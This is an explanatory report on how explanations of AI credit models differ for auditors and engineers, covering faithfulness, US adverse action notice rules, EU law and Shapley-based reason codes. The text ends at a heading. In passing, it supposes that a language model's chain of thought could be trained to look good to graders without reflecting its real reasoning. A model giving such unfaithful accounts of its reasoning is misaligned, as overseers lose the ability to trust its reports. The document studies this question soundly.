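# Explanations of AI models for auditors and for engineers

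## Who are explanations of a model written for?

An explanation of an AI model is an account of why the model produced a particular output, or of how it behaves in general. Banks, courts and software companies want these explanations because many of the models they use run calculations too large for anyone to follow, and a research field called explainable AI develops ways to provide them. What makes an explanation good depends on who uses it. For example, a bank might reject a loan application because the score from its model missed the cutoff. The applicant, a bank examiner who reviews the file some months later, and an engineer who helps maintain the model all want to know why.

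When a bank's model turns down a credit application, the applicant can correct a wrong entry in their credit record, pay down a debt before trying again, or complain of discrimination. The examiner can accept the bank's paperwork or write it up as a possible violation. The engineer can change the model, its training data or the code that feeds it. An explanation like "length of credit history" is fairly useful to the applicant and may satisfy the examiner. But if the opening date of the applicant's oldest account was missing and the bank's code turned the blank into zero years, the engineer needs to know that, and the explanation is only a hint about where to look.

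US law requires a lender to send the applicant an adverse action notice when it denies credit or worsens its terms. The notice must give the principal reasons, meaning the main factors behind the decision, or tell the applicant how to get them. The bank addresses the notice to the applicant but writes it to pass an examiner's review. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rule, publishes its examiners' procedures. The July 2026 edition, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2026), includes a checklist on which the examiner marks Yes or No for the statement of specific reasons and explains any No in the work papers as a possible deficiency. For this part of the checklist, examiners collect the lender's policies, training materials, audits and a sample of loan files, and they interview loan officers. They don't collect the scoring model, though a separate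 fair-lending review may include statistical analysis of the lender's data. Examiners at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another bank regulator, review denied files with a similar checklist. Under the rules in the FDIC's *V-7 Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2024), a lender must keep a copy of each consumer notice for 25 months, and the bank has to be ready to defend the notice during that time.

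### Auditors and engineers

An *auditor* here is any reader outside the team that built a model who can approve, question or penalise it. This includes regulators, bank examiners, external auditors and the company's own compliance officers. An *engineer* is a reader who can change the model, its data or its code and wants to know what to change, which leaves the applicant in neither group.

Auditors and engineers can need very different explanations of the same model. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a payment-fraud system that handles about 4.2 million transactions a day, and roughly three in ten of its fraud alerts are false alarms. Compliance officers and regulators want tamper-evident logs from which they can reconstruct why the system blocked a particular payment, while the data scientists want to know why false alarms cluster around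 certain types of merchant or certain places. Even a perfect explanation of one decision could be nearly useless for understanding a pattern across thousands, and vice versa. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) makes a similar distinction: developers need technical faithfulness and fine detail, while auditors and compliance officers need something comprehensible, structured and aligned with regulatory standards.

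In practice, some auditors need the same kind of technical explanation as engineers. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026) interviewed twenty finance professionals, most of them in Europe. One said that explainability was "for the regulator mostly", which fits the view that explanations are paperwork. But a consultant who certifies AI systems said that explanations grow more technical the further back one traces a decision. A customer is told that the balance is too low, while developers and auditors need the underlying mechanics.

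*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 who work on AI policy. Builders cared more than users about understanding how a system works, and policymakers rated independent audits and information on training data higher than the other groups did. But all three groups put accuracy and privacy at the top. This suggests that auditors and engineers differ less in what they value than in what they can do with an explanation, although policymakers are not quite auditors and the sample of 56 is small.

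### Faithful, plausible, acceptable

The *mechanism* is the computation inside the model that produced the output. An old-fashioned scorecard adds up points for income, debts and so on, so anyone can read its mechanism off the sheet. Nobody can do this with a neural network or hundreds of interacting decision trees, so people turn to a *post-hoc explanation*, which a separate method computes after the fact. A common form is *feature attribution*, a list of numbers for how much each input, such as credit history or debt, contributed to one output. The few largest entries look a lot like principal reasons, which is a good part of why feature attribution appeals to lenders.

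*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard statement of the difference between an explanation's plausibility and its faithfulness. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation seems to a reader, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it represents what the model did to reach its output. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system in which an extra component, trained on justifications that people wrote, writes a justification for each prediction. Its text will sound sensible because it learned to produce sensible text, but nothing ties that text to how the model made the prediction. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, which may be the worst combination. For example, a judge might see a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and take the explanation for the model's real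 grounds.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human approval can't measure faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. An explanation that helps people do their jobs better isn't necessarily faithful either. They imagine a tool that highlights words in a text to explain a model's answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their performance would improve, although the highlights have no connection to how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg also point to evidence that experts over-trust explanations, so engineers aren't immune.

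They add that faithfulness comes in degrees. Every explanation simplifies, so a critic can always find an input for which it departs from what the model did. Explanations should therefore be judged on whether they are faithful enough for their purpose.

An explanation can be judged faithful or unfaithful only once it is clear what claim it makes. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that three published measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One of the paper's examples helps explain why. Suppose a model applies a penalty if either of two factors is bad, the penalty alone is enough for rejection, and an applicant is bad on both. The lender's rejection notice names only the first factor. If readers take this to mean that the first factor was enough for rejection, the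 notice is true, because fixing only the second factor would not change the outcome. If they take it to mean that the decision depended on the first factor, the notice is false, because fixing only that factor would not change the outcome either.

*Acceptability* is how well an explanation satisfies the rule or the person that must approve it. It differs from plausibility, as lending law shows. "You did not reach our qualifying score" is plausible and, as far as it goes, faithful, but it is insufficient under the CFPB's procedures. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, its official commentary on the notice rule, requires a lender to disclose a reason such as "age of automobile" if that was the actual reason, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness. That explanation is acceptable and faithful but not very plausible. The requirement also shows that a rule can make explanations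 reflect the mechanism more closely.

### Three ways to differ

When an auditor and an engineer have different explanations of the same output, often nobody has misled the auditor.

One explanation may leave out detail that another includes. The bank writes "length of credit history" in the notice, the engineer's bug report has "blank opening date read as zero years", and both are true. The CFPB's comments expressly permit this kind of omission. A lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against someone, and may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. But a notice purports to give the principal reasons, so omitting one does more than leave out detail, and the same comments forbid it.

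An explanation for an auditor and one for an engineer may compare the same case with different alternatives. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) points out that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened *rather than* something else, and that they often leave the alternative unstated. Jacovi and Goldberg's *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) gives the example of thirst, which explains why someone drank water rather than nothing, but not why they drank water rather than tea.

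In lending, the unspoken alternative is the *reference applicant*, the approved or average applicant with whom the lender compares the rejected one. Suppose our applicant earns 20 points for credit history and 30 for level of debt. The averages for applicants who just passed are 35 and 38, so compared with them, the applicant's larger shortfall is in credit history (15 points against 8). The averages for all applicants are 25 and 45, which makes the larger shortfall debt (15 against 5). The CFPB's comments allow either comparison, so the lender can truthfully list either reason first, from the same model and file. An engineer may want a comparison that no notice would contain, such as why this month's version of the model rejected someone whom last month's version would have approved.

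Another possibility is that one of the explanations is false, as when a bank writes "length of credit history" but a suspicion of fraud decided the case. Asurity's *Accuracy of Adverse Action Notices*, a compliance vendor's article and so not the strongest source, describes a consent order against a card lender whose internal messages showed that staff gave pretextual reasons when they turned people down for possible credit abuse. The case is a clear example of false explanations, but it isn't evidence about explanation software, because people wrote the pretexts.

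An explanation is unfaithful only if it is false. An engineer who finds a notice useless has shown only that it omits too much or answers a different question. To show that it is false, the engineer would need to test it against the model.

### The drift hypothesis

The best argument for expecting auditors to receive false explanations comes from *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022). The paper distinguishes cooperative settings, such as debugging, where the provider and the recipient of an explanation both want the model to work, from adversarial ones, such as a loan denial that the customer may contest. In the loan case, the bank expects people to use its explanation against it, so it has no incentive to offer true insight and a strong incentive to make the decision hard to challenge. It can also influence what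 the explanation shows, because post-hoc methods give different results depending on choices that outsiders rarely see.

That shows a motive and an opportunity, but not how often lenders or developers act on them. They also have a motive not to, since a false notice breaks the law and someone could detect it.

*Drift* is a loss of faithfulness caused by making an explanation more acceptable. The drift hypothesis is that when explanations are revised so that auditors are more likely to approve them, while the model and its outputs stay the same, the revised explanations will on average misstate what the model did more than the originals.

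A comparison of that kind would be evidence for the hypothesis if it measured faithfulness by experiments on the model, not by asking readers. The evidence would be stronger if researchers could vary the pressure for approval and found that errors rose and fell with it. Evidence against the hypothesis would be explanations that stay as faithful, or become more faithful, as they become more acceptable. They might become more faithful, perhaps, because the auditor checks them against the model and rejects the false ones. A short notice is not evidence either way. Nor is an explanation that was wrong before anyone tried to make it acceptable, since a poor post-hoc method can mislead everyone equally.

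It is hard to establish what caused drift, and a claim about it needs a control like the one in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026), which studied a related problem. The researchers took a language model that predicts alleged human-rights violations from the facts of court cases and retrained it with a penalty meant to reduce stereotyping. In all five training runs, the words that a post-hoc method picked out as important were then worse at reproducing the model's prediction on their own. A control with the penalty's word pairs shuffled into nonsense had the same effect, so the fairness content wasn't responsible. The penalty also hadn't made the model fairer.

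The definition misses some bad behaviour. A *counterfactual explanation* names a change that would have reversed the decision, such as an income 10,000 euros higher. There are usually several such changes, and a lender can pick the least embarrassing one. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) studies this practice and relays calls for standards that would stop providers tailoring explanations entirely at their own discretion. Each statement picked this way may be true, so cherry-picking counts as omission, not drift, even when the lender acts in bad faith. If every convenient selection counted as unfaithful, almost any short explanation would too.

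Three kinds of explanation offer a chance to test the hypothesis, and the pressure for approval comes from a different source in each. For the adverse action notice, it comes from a legal rule and the examiners who enforce it. A *model card* is a document that a developer publishes on a model's intended use, tests, limits and risks. (A *system card* covers the whole deployed system and is usually longer.) Readers of model cards are mostly professionals. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, 76% of builders and 70% of policymakers knew of model cards, compared with 32% of ordinary users. A *chain of thought* is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. Here the pressure can come from training, if developers reward the model for reasoning that looks good to the person or program grading it.

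## What must a lender tell a rejected applicant?

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending on grounds such as race, sex, religion and age. In 1976 Congress amended it so that lenders must also give reasons when they turn someone down. Section 1002.9 of Regulation B, the CFPB's rule under the Act, covers notices, and the CFPB's official comments on that section contain most of the detail about choosing and wording the reasons.

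### Who gets a notice, and when

Adverse action includes refusing a loan, closing an existing account, worsening its terms and refusing to raise a credit limit, according to the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022).

The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision, and 30 days after taking adverse action on an existing account to notify the account holder. If the lender makes a counteroffer that the applicant doesn't accept, it has 90 days. The notice must be in writing, name the lender and the federal agency that oversees it, state the action taken, and include a set paragraph on the ban on discrimination. It must also either give specific reasons or tell the applicant that they may ask for them within 60 days. If the applicant asks, the lender has 30 days to provide them.

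The duty is lighter in some cases. A lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous calendar year can give the whole notice orally. A business with revenues above $1 million gets written reasons only if it asks for them in writing.

### What counts as a specific reason

Regulation B requires a lender to give the specific, principal reasons for its decision. The lender can't cite its "internal standards or policies" or tell applicants only that their score was too low. If it had enough information to decide, it also can't give an incomplete application as the reason.

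Under comment 9(b)(2)-2, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". On its own, this would let a lender name a factor that the model scored but that hardly affected the decision. Comment 9(b)(2)-4 partly prevents this. If the decision was based on a scoring system, the lender may name only factors that the system scored and must include every one that was a principal reason. Neither comment defines "principal", though a lender whose model uses hundreds of inputs needs a definition.

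The CFPB sets no limit on the number of reasons a lender can give, but comments that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. If six factors contributed about equally, a lender that follows this advice and lists four has arguably left out two principal reasons. The ban on leaving out principal reasons is firmer than the advice, so listing all six looks safer legally, though it is probably worse for the applicant.

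Comment 9(b)(2)-3, already described, lets a lender leave out how or why a factor counted. Under comment 9(b)(2)-5, no single method of selecting reasons is mandatory. The lender may use either of the two comparisons described earlier, with applicants who barely passed or with all applicants, or any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to either. Both comparisons require a separate score for each factor, as on a scorecard. If a model's factors interact, the lender has to construct those scores first, and there is more than one way to do so.

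Under some of the comments, the reasons in the notice depend on how the lender reached its decision. Many lenders combine a score with a review by a loan officer. If the applicant failed at the scoring stage, the reasons must come from the score. If the applicant passed that stage but the officer rejected the application, the reasons must come from the officer's review, even if the score used the same factors. If the score was borderline and the officer then rejected the application, the reasons must come from both. If a single fact such as a bankruptcy triggers automatic denial, the lender must name that fact. An engineer would want much of the same information, since it shows which part of the system to look at.

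### A second list of reasons

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) separately requires a lender that relied on a credit score to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. CFPB (2024), a circular on sample notices, quotes the statute's definition, under which the key factors are listed in order of importance. The ECOA comments don't require any order. The FCRA's notice duties also apply to employers, landlords and insurers who act on consumer reports.

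Lenders can't use the FCRA list as a substitute for the ECOA reasons, because the two lists may explain different models. Suppose a credit bureau gives an applicant a low score mainly because of high card balances, while the lender's model rejects the applicant mainly because the loan is large for their income. The applicant may receive both lists in one letter, and both can be accurate. Someone who reads only the FCRA list might spend a year paying down cards and then be rejected again because the loan is still large for their income.

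A borrower denied credit over rental history has different rights depending on how the lender obtained the record, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

### What the reasons are for

In its 2022 circular, the CFPB drew on court decisions and a 1976 Senate report to explain the purposes of the notice. The notice is meant to deter discrimination, on the theory that lenders who must explain their decisions will be less inclined to discriminate. It is also meant to teach applicants what to improve and let them correct mistakes when the lender acted on wrong information. Congress also hoped it would increase competition between lenders.

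These purposes can call for different notices. Deterrence requires the lender to state the true grounds of its decision, even if the applicant can't change them, because a lender that could substitute a harmless reason would have little to fear. Education and error correction are better served by a notice that lists the factors that would most affect the decision if they changed.

Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a rejection notice omits the factors whose correction would lower the applicant's measured risk the most. A short credit history and high card balances together add 4 to a model's measure of default risk, but neither adds anything without the other. Late payments add 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5, each independently. A method proposed by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo splits joint effects evenly, so it assigns 2 each to credit history and card balances. A notice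 with room for two reasons therefore lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting the card balances alone would lower the risk measure by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the balances were a reporting error, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check them.

Lenders shouldn't necessarily rank factors by what happens when each one changes alone. In the earlier example, where either of two bad factors could trigger a penalty, that rule would credit neither, because changing just one leaves the penalty in place. Shanklin and colleagues seem right to conclude that the legal setting supports some choices, such as comparing the applicant with someone near the approval cutoff, but leaves open how to treat joint effects. A notice could satisfy the accuracy comments under one reading of "principal reasons" and still not help an applicant who needed to find an error.

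Errors are also harder to find because lenders don't have to say how a factor counted. In the earlier example of the blank account-opening date, an applicant with a twenty-year-old account might be puzzled enough by "length of credit history" to complain. But an applicant with a five-year-old account could easily accept the reason, because the notice doesn't give the value the model used.

### Complex algorithms and the withdrawn circulars

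Regulators wrote the comments with scorecards and loan officers in mind, and the CFPB later issued two circulars on how they apply to complex models. In the 2022 circular, it said that lenders may not use an algorithm that prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own model is no defence. In a footnote, it added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models".

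Regulation B comes with sample forms that list common reasons for rejecting an applicant. In Circular 2023-03, released in September 2023, the CFPB wrote that a lender breaks the law by ticking the closest reason if it isn't the real one. For example, if a model rejects someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be acceptable, even if the lender believes that profession matters because it predicts income. If a lender cuts a credit limit because of where someone shops, "purchasing history" is probably too vague, and the notice may need to give the type of shop or the goods bought.

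As with "age of automobile", the CFPB preferred the less plausible reason. It rejected "insufficient projected income" because the phrase described the lender's theory about the factor instead of the factor the model used.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The CFPB, under new leadership, withdrew more than fifty other documents the same day. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) gave general reasons and didn't discuss the content of either circular. The bureau said it wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced compliance burdens. It also said that it needed less guidance because it was cutting back enforcement, and that it saw no strong reliance on the documents, which were mostly non-binding. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

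The withdrawal left the legal duty in place. The CFPB did not withdraw the official comments requiring accuracy or the comment to Regulation B's appendix that bans ticking the closest reason. A lender could now try arguing that its model is too complex to explain, but the argument would probably fail because neither the Act nor Regulation B makes an exception for complex models. Lenders no longer have a plain statement that they must validate post-hoc explanations, a step that CFPB examiners had found some of them skipping. The cut in enforcement may matter more than the withdrawn text, although other bank regulators and state attorneys general can also enforce federal consumer finance law.

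### The 2026 rule

On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a rule amending Regulation B, effective 21 July. The rule removed the "effects test", also known as disparate impact, under which a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group, even if the lender didn't intend to discriminate. The practice was allowed if it met a legitimate business need that less harmful means couldn't reasonably meet. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, written by consumer advocates who criticize the rule, lists the adverse action notice among the provisions it left unchanged.

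GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report to Congress on the rule, says the CFPB expected lower compliance costs for lenders but had no data to quantify them. The bureau also acknowledged that some consumers might face weaker legal protection or greater barriers to credit.

The rule probably affects notices less than it seems to. Shanklin and colleagues point out that the notice mainly deters direct discrimination, which remains illegal. But the rule weakens one federal incentive for lenders to study how their models treat different groups, and engineers could also have used those studies to find faults. Some of that incentive remains because disparate-impact claims are still available under the Fair Housing Act for mortgages and under some state laws.

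The revised comments still forbid neutral criteria that act as proxies for a protected characteristic, if the lender designed or applied them intending to favour or disadvantage people based on that characteristic. PYMNTS reported that the Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records used in lending can serve as proxies for unfair practices. A notice that lists "rental history" as a reason might be accurate without showing whether rental history was a proxy for something else.

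The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued in May 2026 to overturn the rule. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that they didn't ask the court to suspend it in the meantime, and that written arguments run until 12 January 2027. The revised regulation applies until the court rules otherwise.

### What the states have added

States can go further. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, over allegations that included harm from its AI underwriting. Colorado's amended AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data that the AI used to deny a loan or account, and give them a way to correct inaccuracies. The state has since adopted rules that add loan servicing and debt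 collection to the law's definition of financial services, according to *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026).

The right to see the data could help correct errors more than better-worded reasons would. In the example of the blank opening date, the applicant could see that the bank had recorded zero years, provided the bank shows the value the model received and not just the blank entry in the original record. An engineer could also use that value to reproduce the fault.

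### The bank's other document

Banks keep model-risk documentation, an internal record that applicants never see. It describes what a model is for, how the bank built and tested it, and where it may fail. The bank's own reviewers use it, as do examiners who check how the bank manages its models. It covers the whole model and can include technical detail, whereas the notice to the applicant covers one decision in a few phrases.

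On 17 April 2026, the three main federal bank regulators replaced the model risk management framework that had applied since 2011, which bankers knew by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The regulators expect the new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2, to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the other guidance that was also withdrawn, including a 1997 bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, on how to examine credit-scoring models.

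The new guidance has little legal force. regreport.info's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the FDIC's statement that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* says the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI but covers other AI models. It therefore applies to a conventional machine-learning credit score but not to a language model that reads applications and writes recommendations.

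The short document for the applicant must by law be accurate. The long document, where a bank would normally record its tests of that accuracy, is covered only by guidance that the bank can ignore without criticism. A careful bank will still run the tests, because a false notice breaks the law however good the bank's records are. But an examiner who sees only policies and loan files can't easily tell whether a bank ran them.

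In November 2026, Better Markets, a group that campaigns for tougher financial regulation, made a related complaint about a separate OCC framework for supervising AI. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group believes the framework ignores the risk that AI models will reject creditworthy people without a clear reason. The article relies on Better Markets' own material, so it is better evidence of the complaint than of the framework's contents. The group wants independent audits of lending models and a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI. ECOA already guarantees most consumers an explanation, at least on request. The audits would be the bigger change, since they could test whether the explanations are true.

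### How European law differs

In the leading European case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a phone contract worth ten euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing too weak. CK asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. On 27 February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in case C-203/22 that this means describing "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data the firm used and how. Neither the algorithm itself nor a list of every computational step is enough. This account of the judgment comes from SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a blog post and so a weak source for the law.

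The Court therefore requires lenders to explain how the applicant's data affected the decision, which Regulation B lets them leave out. It also rejected the idea that the most complete technical explanation is the best one for the person affected. An engineer might find the raw algorithm useful, but CK could not have used it. Both systems require the explanation to match what the model did, but the US comments are more definite about what a lender must include.

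Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the organisation that used the AI system. It covers decisions that significantly affect someone and rely on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The organisation must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right, so for a credit applicant it may add little to the GDPR as the Court now reads it. Under the Act as passed in 2024, the right starts on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. That wouldn't automatically postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter, but the right depends on the same definition of high-risk systems, so its practical starting date is less certain.

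## How is a complex credit score turned into a few reasons?

A credit model may use hundreds of inputs, but a rejection notice seldom gives more than four reasons. To produce these reasons, a lender typically scores the applicant, chooses a reference applicant, divides the difference between their scores among the inputs, groups related inputs, ranks the groups, and looks up a standard phrase for each of the top few. Every step loses information, usually by leaving out detail or choosing one comparison among several, but some steps can also make the notice false.

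Lenders rarely explain how they turn a complex credit score into a few reasons. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) wrote that it was unclear whether firms use the two comparisons suggested in the comments to Regulation B. Researchers at Wells Fargo have published one detailed procedure. Shanklin and colleagues report that the bank later filed a patent application for it, but that doesn't mean the bank uses it to write its own notices.

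### The score and the reference applicant

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates the Wells Fargo procedure on 50,000 simulated credit card customers. A neural network uses ten inputs to estimate the probability that a customer will default within 18 months. An imaginary lender declines anyone above 25%. It rejects one applicant with an estimate of 29.4% and must explain why.

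Any explanation of this score starts from the values that reached the model. If the bank's code has already turned a blank account-opening date into zero years, every later step will treat zero years as a fact about the applicant. For an engineer, the missing date may be the most important thing the explanation leaves out, and improving the later steps can't fix this.

The procedure works with log-odds instead of probabilities. The odds of default are the probability of default divided by the probability of no default, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. The applicant's 29.4% probability of default corresponds to log-odds of −0.88. The reference is an imaginary approved applicant at the 75th percentile on every input, with a default probability of 1.6% and log-odds of −4.12. The difference to explain is 3.24.

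Most of that difference has little to do with the rejection. The 25% cutoff corresponds to log-odds of −1.10, so the applicant missed it by only 0.22, while the reference applicant cleared it by 3.02. Dividing up the full 3.24 mostly explains why the applicant isn't an excellent customer. Nair and colleagues discuss other references, including the point on the approval boundary closest to the applicant, which would work much better for explaining why the applicant was rejected rather than approved.

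Credit-scoring companies compare people with an even more distant standard, a perfect score. VantageScore's *Did You Know* explains that a person who scores 825 out of 850 still receives reasons, which account for the missing 25 points. myFICO's *What Are Credit Score Reason Codes?* says the same of people with very high FICO scores. A rejected applicant may therefore receive one list explaining why their credit score isn't perfect and another explaining why the lender rejected them. Both lists can be accurate because they involve different comparisons, but few applicants would guess that from the wording.

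### Dividing the difference among the inputs

Nair and colleagues divide the 3.24 using Baseline Shapley, a method that Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) proposed for machine-learning models in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. It adapts a 1953 rule by Lloyd Shapley for sharing the gains of a cooperative game among the players. The method starts with the reference applicant, switches the inputs one at a time to the rejected applicant's values, and records how much each switch changes the log-odds. When inputs interact, the change from each switch depends on which inputs have already switched, so the method averages each input's change over every possible order.

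In symbols, the contribution of input *k* is

$$E_k=\sum_{S\subseteq K\setminus\{k\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|K|-|S|-1)!}{|K|!}\Big[f(S\cup\{k\})-f(S)\Big]$$

Here *K* is the set of all inputs, and |*K*| is how many there are. *S* is a set of inputs that have already switched, and *f*(*S*) is the model's log-odds when the inputs in *S* have the rejected applicant's values and all others have the reference applicant's. The bracket is the effect of switching *k* next. The fraction in front is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *k*. The contributions always add up to the whole difference. With ten inputs, the lender must run the model 1,024 times, once for each combination. Nair and colleagues consider the calculation practical for up to about 20 inputs.

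For the applicant at 29.4%, the age of their oldest credit account contributes 1.93, or about 60% of the difference. The number of credit inquiries (lenders' requests to see their credit record) in the past year contributes 1.01, and the other eight inputs together contribute the remaining 0.30.

Some of the intermediate combinations may describe people who could not exist. If the lender switches the card balance but not the credit limit or the percentage of the limit in use, the three numbers are inconsistent. Nair and colleagues warn that a model is unreliable on combinations far from its training data. The resulting contributions are faithful in the narrow sense that the model does produce those outputs, but they partly describe its behaviour in cases that will never occur.

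Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies certain conditions of fairness, but that is a weak defence of a lender's numbers. Sundararajan and Najmi show that there are many ways to apply the rule to a model, and that they give very different results. Some even attribute part of the score to inputs that the model doesn't use, and a notice based on such a result could be plainly false. Baseline Shapley avoids this error, since switching an unused input changes nothing. It has also been proved unique under its own conditions, but the proof doesn't establish which reference the lender should use.

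### Factors that work together

Shapley methods reduce each factor to a single number, which can hide how the factors combine. The formula shows how this happens in the previous section's example from Shanklin and colleagues. Late payments add 3, inquiries add 2.5, and credit history and card utilization (how close balances are to the limit) add 4, but only together, for a total difference of 9.5 in log-odds.

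Credit history adds nothing in the half of all orders where it switches before utilization, and the full 4 in the half where it switches after it. Its average is therefore 2, and so is utilization's. Both rank below late payments and inquiries, so a notice with two reasons leaves them both out.

In their counter-case, either bad factor alone triggers the penalty. Suppose the penalty for history and utilization is again 4. Whichever factor switches first adds 4 and the other adds nothing, so each again averages 2.

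| Factor | Contribution in both cases | Drop if corrected alone, penalty needs both | Drop if corrected alone, either triggers penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| High card utilization | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Baseline Shapley gives the same four numbers in both cases, so the lender sends the same notice. But in one case the applicant can remove the whole penalty by fixing either factor, and in the other they would have to fix both. An engineer who sees only the contributions can't tell the cases apart either. The lender could distinguish them from results it already has, because computing the contributions involves running the model with a single factor at its reference value and the rest at the applicant's. The formula hides the difference by averaging these results with the others.

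A reasonable argument for averaging is that it splits the joint effect between the factors. When the penalty needs both factors, the four individual corrections add up to 13.5, although the actual difference is 9.5, because they count the joint effect twice. Shanklin and colleagues reply that this argument supports the ranking only if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of responsibility, which isn't stated in the comments to Regulation B. The late payments and inquiries listed in the example notice did count against the applicant, so the notice's only possible fault is that it leaves something out.

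It's hard to know how often this matters in practice. In the Wells Fargo simulation, the noticeable interactions were between inputs that measure nearly the same thing, such as two measures of utilization. A lender that groups those inputs before applying the formula avoids splitting their joint effect. Grouping wouldn't help with history and utilization, which would normally belong to different groups. But the researchers designed the simulated data themselves, so the simulation is weak evidence about real borrowers.

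### The same applicant with a different reason

Agus Sudjianto, one of the Wells Fargo researchers, later studied how much the choice of reference applicant affects the result. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated five populations of borrowers and trained a model made of many decision trees on each. Each model declined the riskiest 20%. The researchers then compared each of 400 declined applicants per population with 50 applicants who had narrowly passed.

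They chose the 50 in two ways, first at random from everyone who had narrowly passed, and then by picking those the model's trees had sorted most like the declined applicant. The leading reason changed for 32% of the declined applicants, although the applicants and the model stayed the same. For 11% it changed from late payments to revolving credit (credit cards and similar accounts), and for 5% it changed the other way.

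Because the borrowers were simulated, Sudjianto and Burakov could also replace the trained model with the true formula for default risk. Making this swap while keeping the references fixed changed the leading reason for only about 7% of applicants. So the choice of reference affected far more explanations than the model's mistakes did.

They describe one applicant in detail, chosen because the change was unusually large. The applicant had used 53% of their credit limit and had recently fallen at least 90 days behind on an account. The table gives the contributions to the gap in log-odds.

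| Group of inputs | Compared with a random sample who narrowly passed | Compared with similar applicants who narrowly passed |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Revolving credit | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Age of credit file | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| Everything else | −0.44 | +0.01 |
| Total gap | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The random sample had also used 53% of their limits on average, so card use didn't explain why they passed and the applicant didn't. Only about half of them had any late payments. The similar applicants had all paid late at some point, which made late payments less distinctive, but they had used only 27% of their limits. Both columns are correct, but a notice based on the first comparison wouldn't mention revolving credit, because it counted slightly in the applicant's favour.

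The 32% probably overstates how much a full notice would change. If the lender lists four reasons drawn from six groups, a new leading reason will often have been on the list already, and ECOA doesn't require the reasons to be in any order. Still, a lender could sometimes avoid giving a particular reason by changing its reference applicants, and an examiner who saw only the notice would see no grounds to object.

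### What a factor reveals about default

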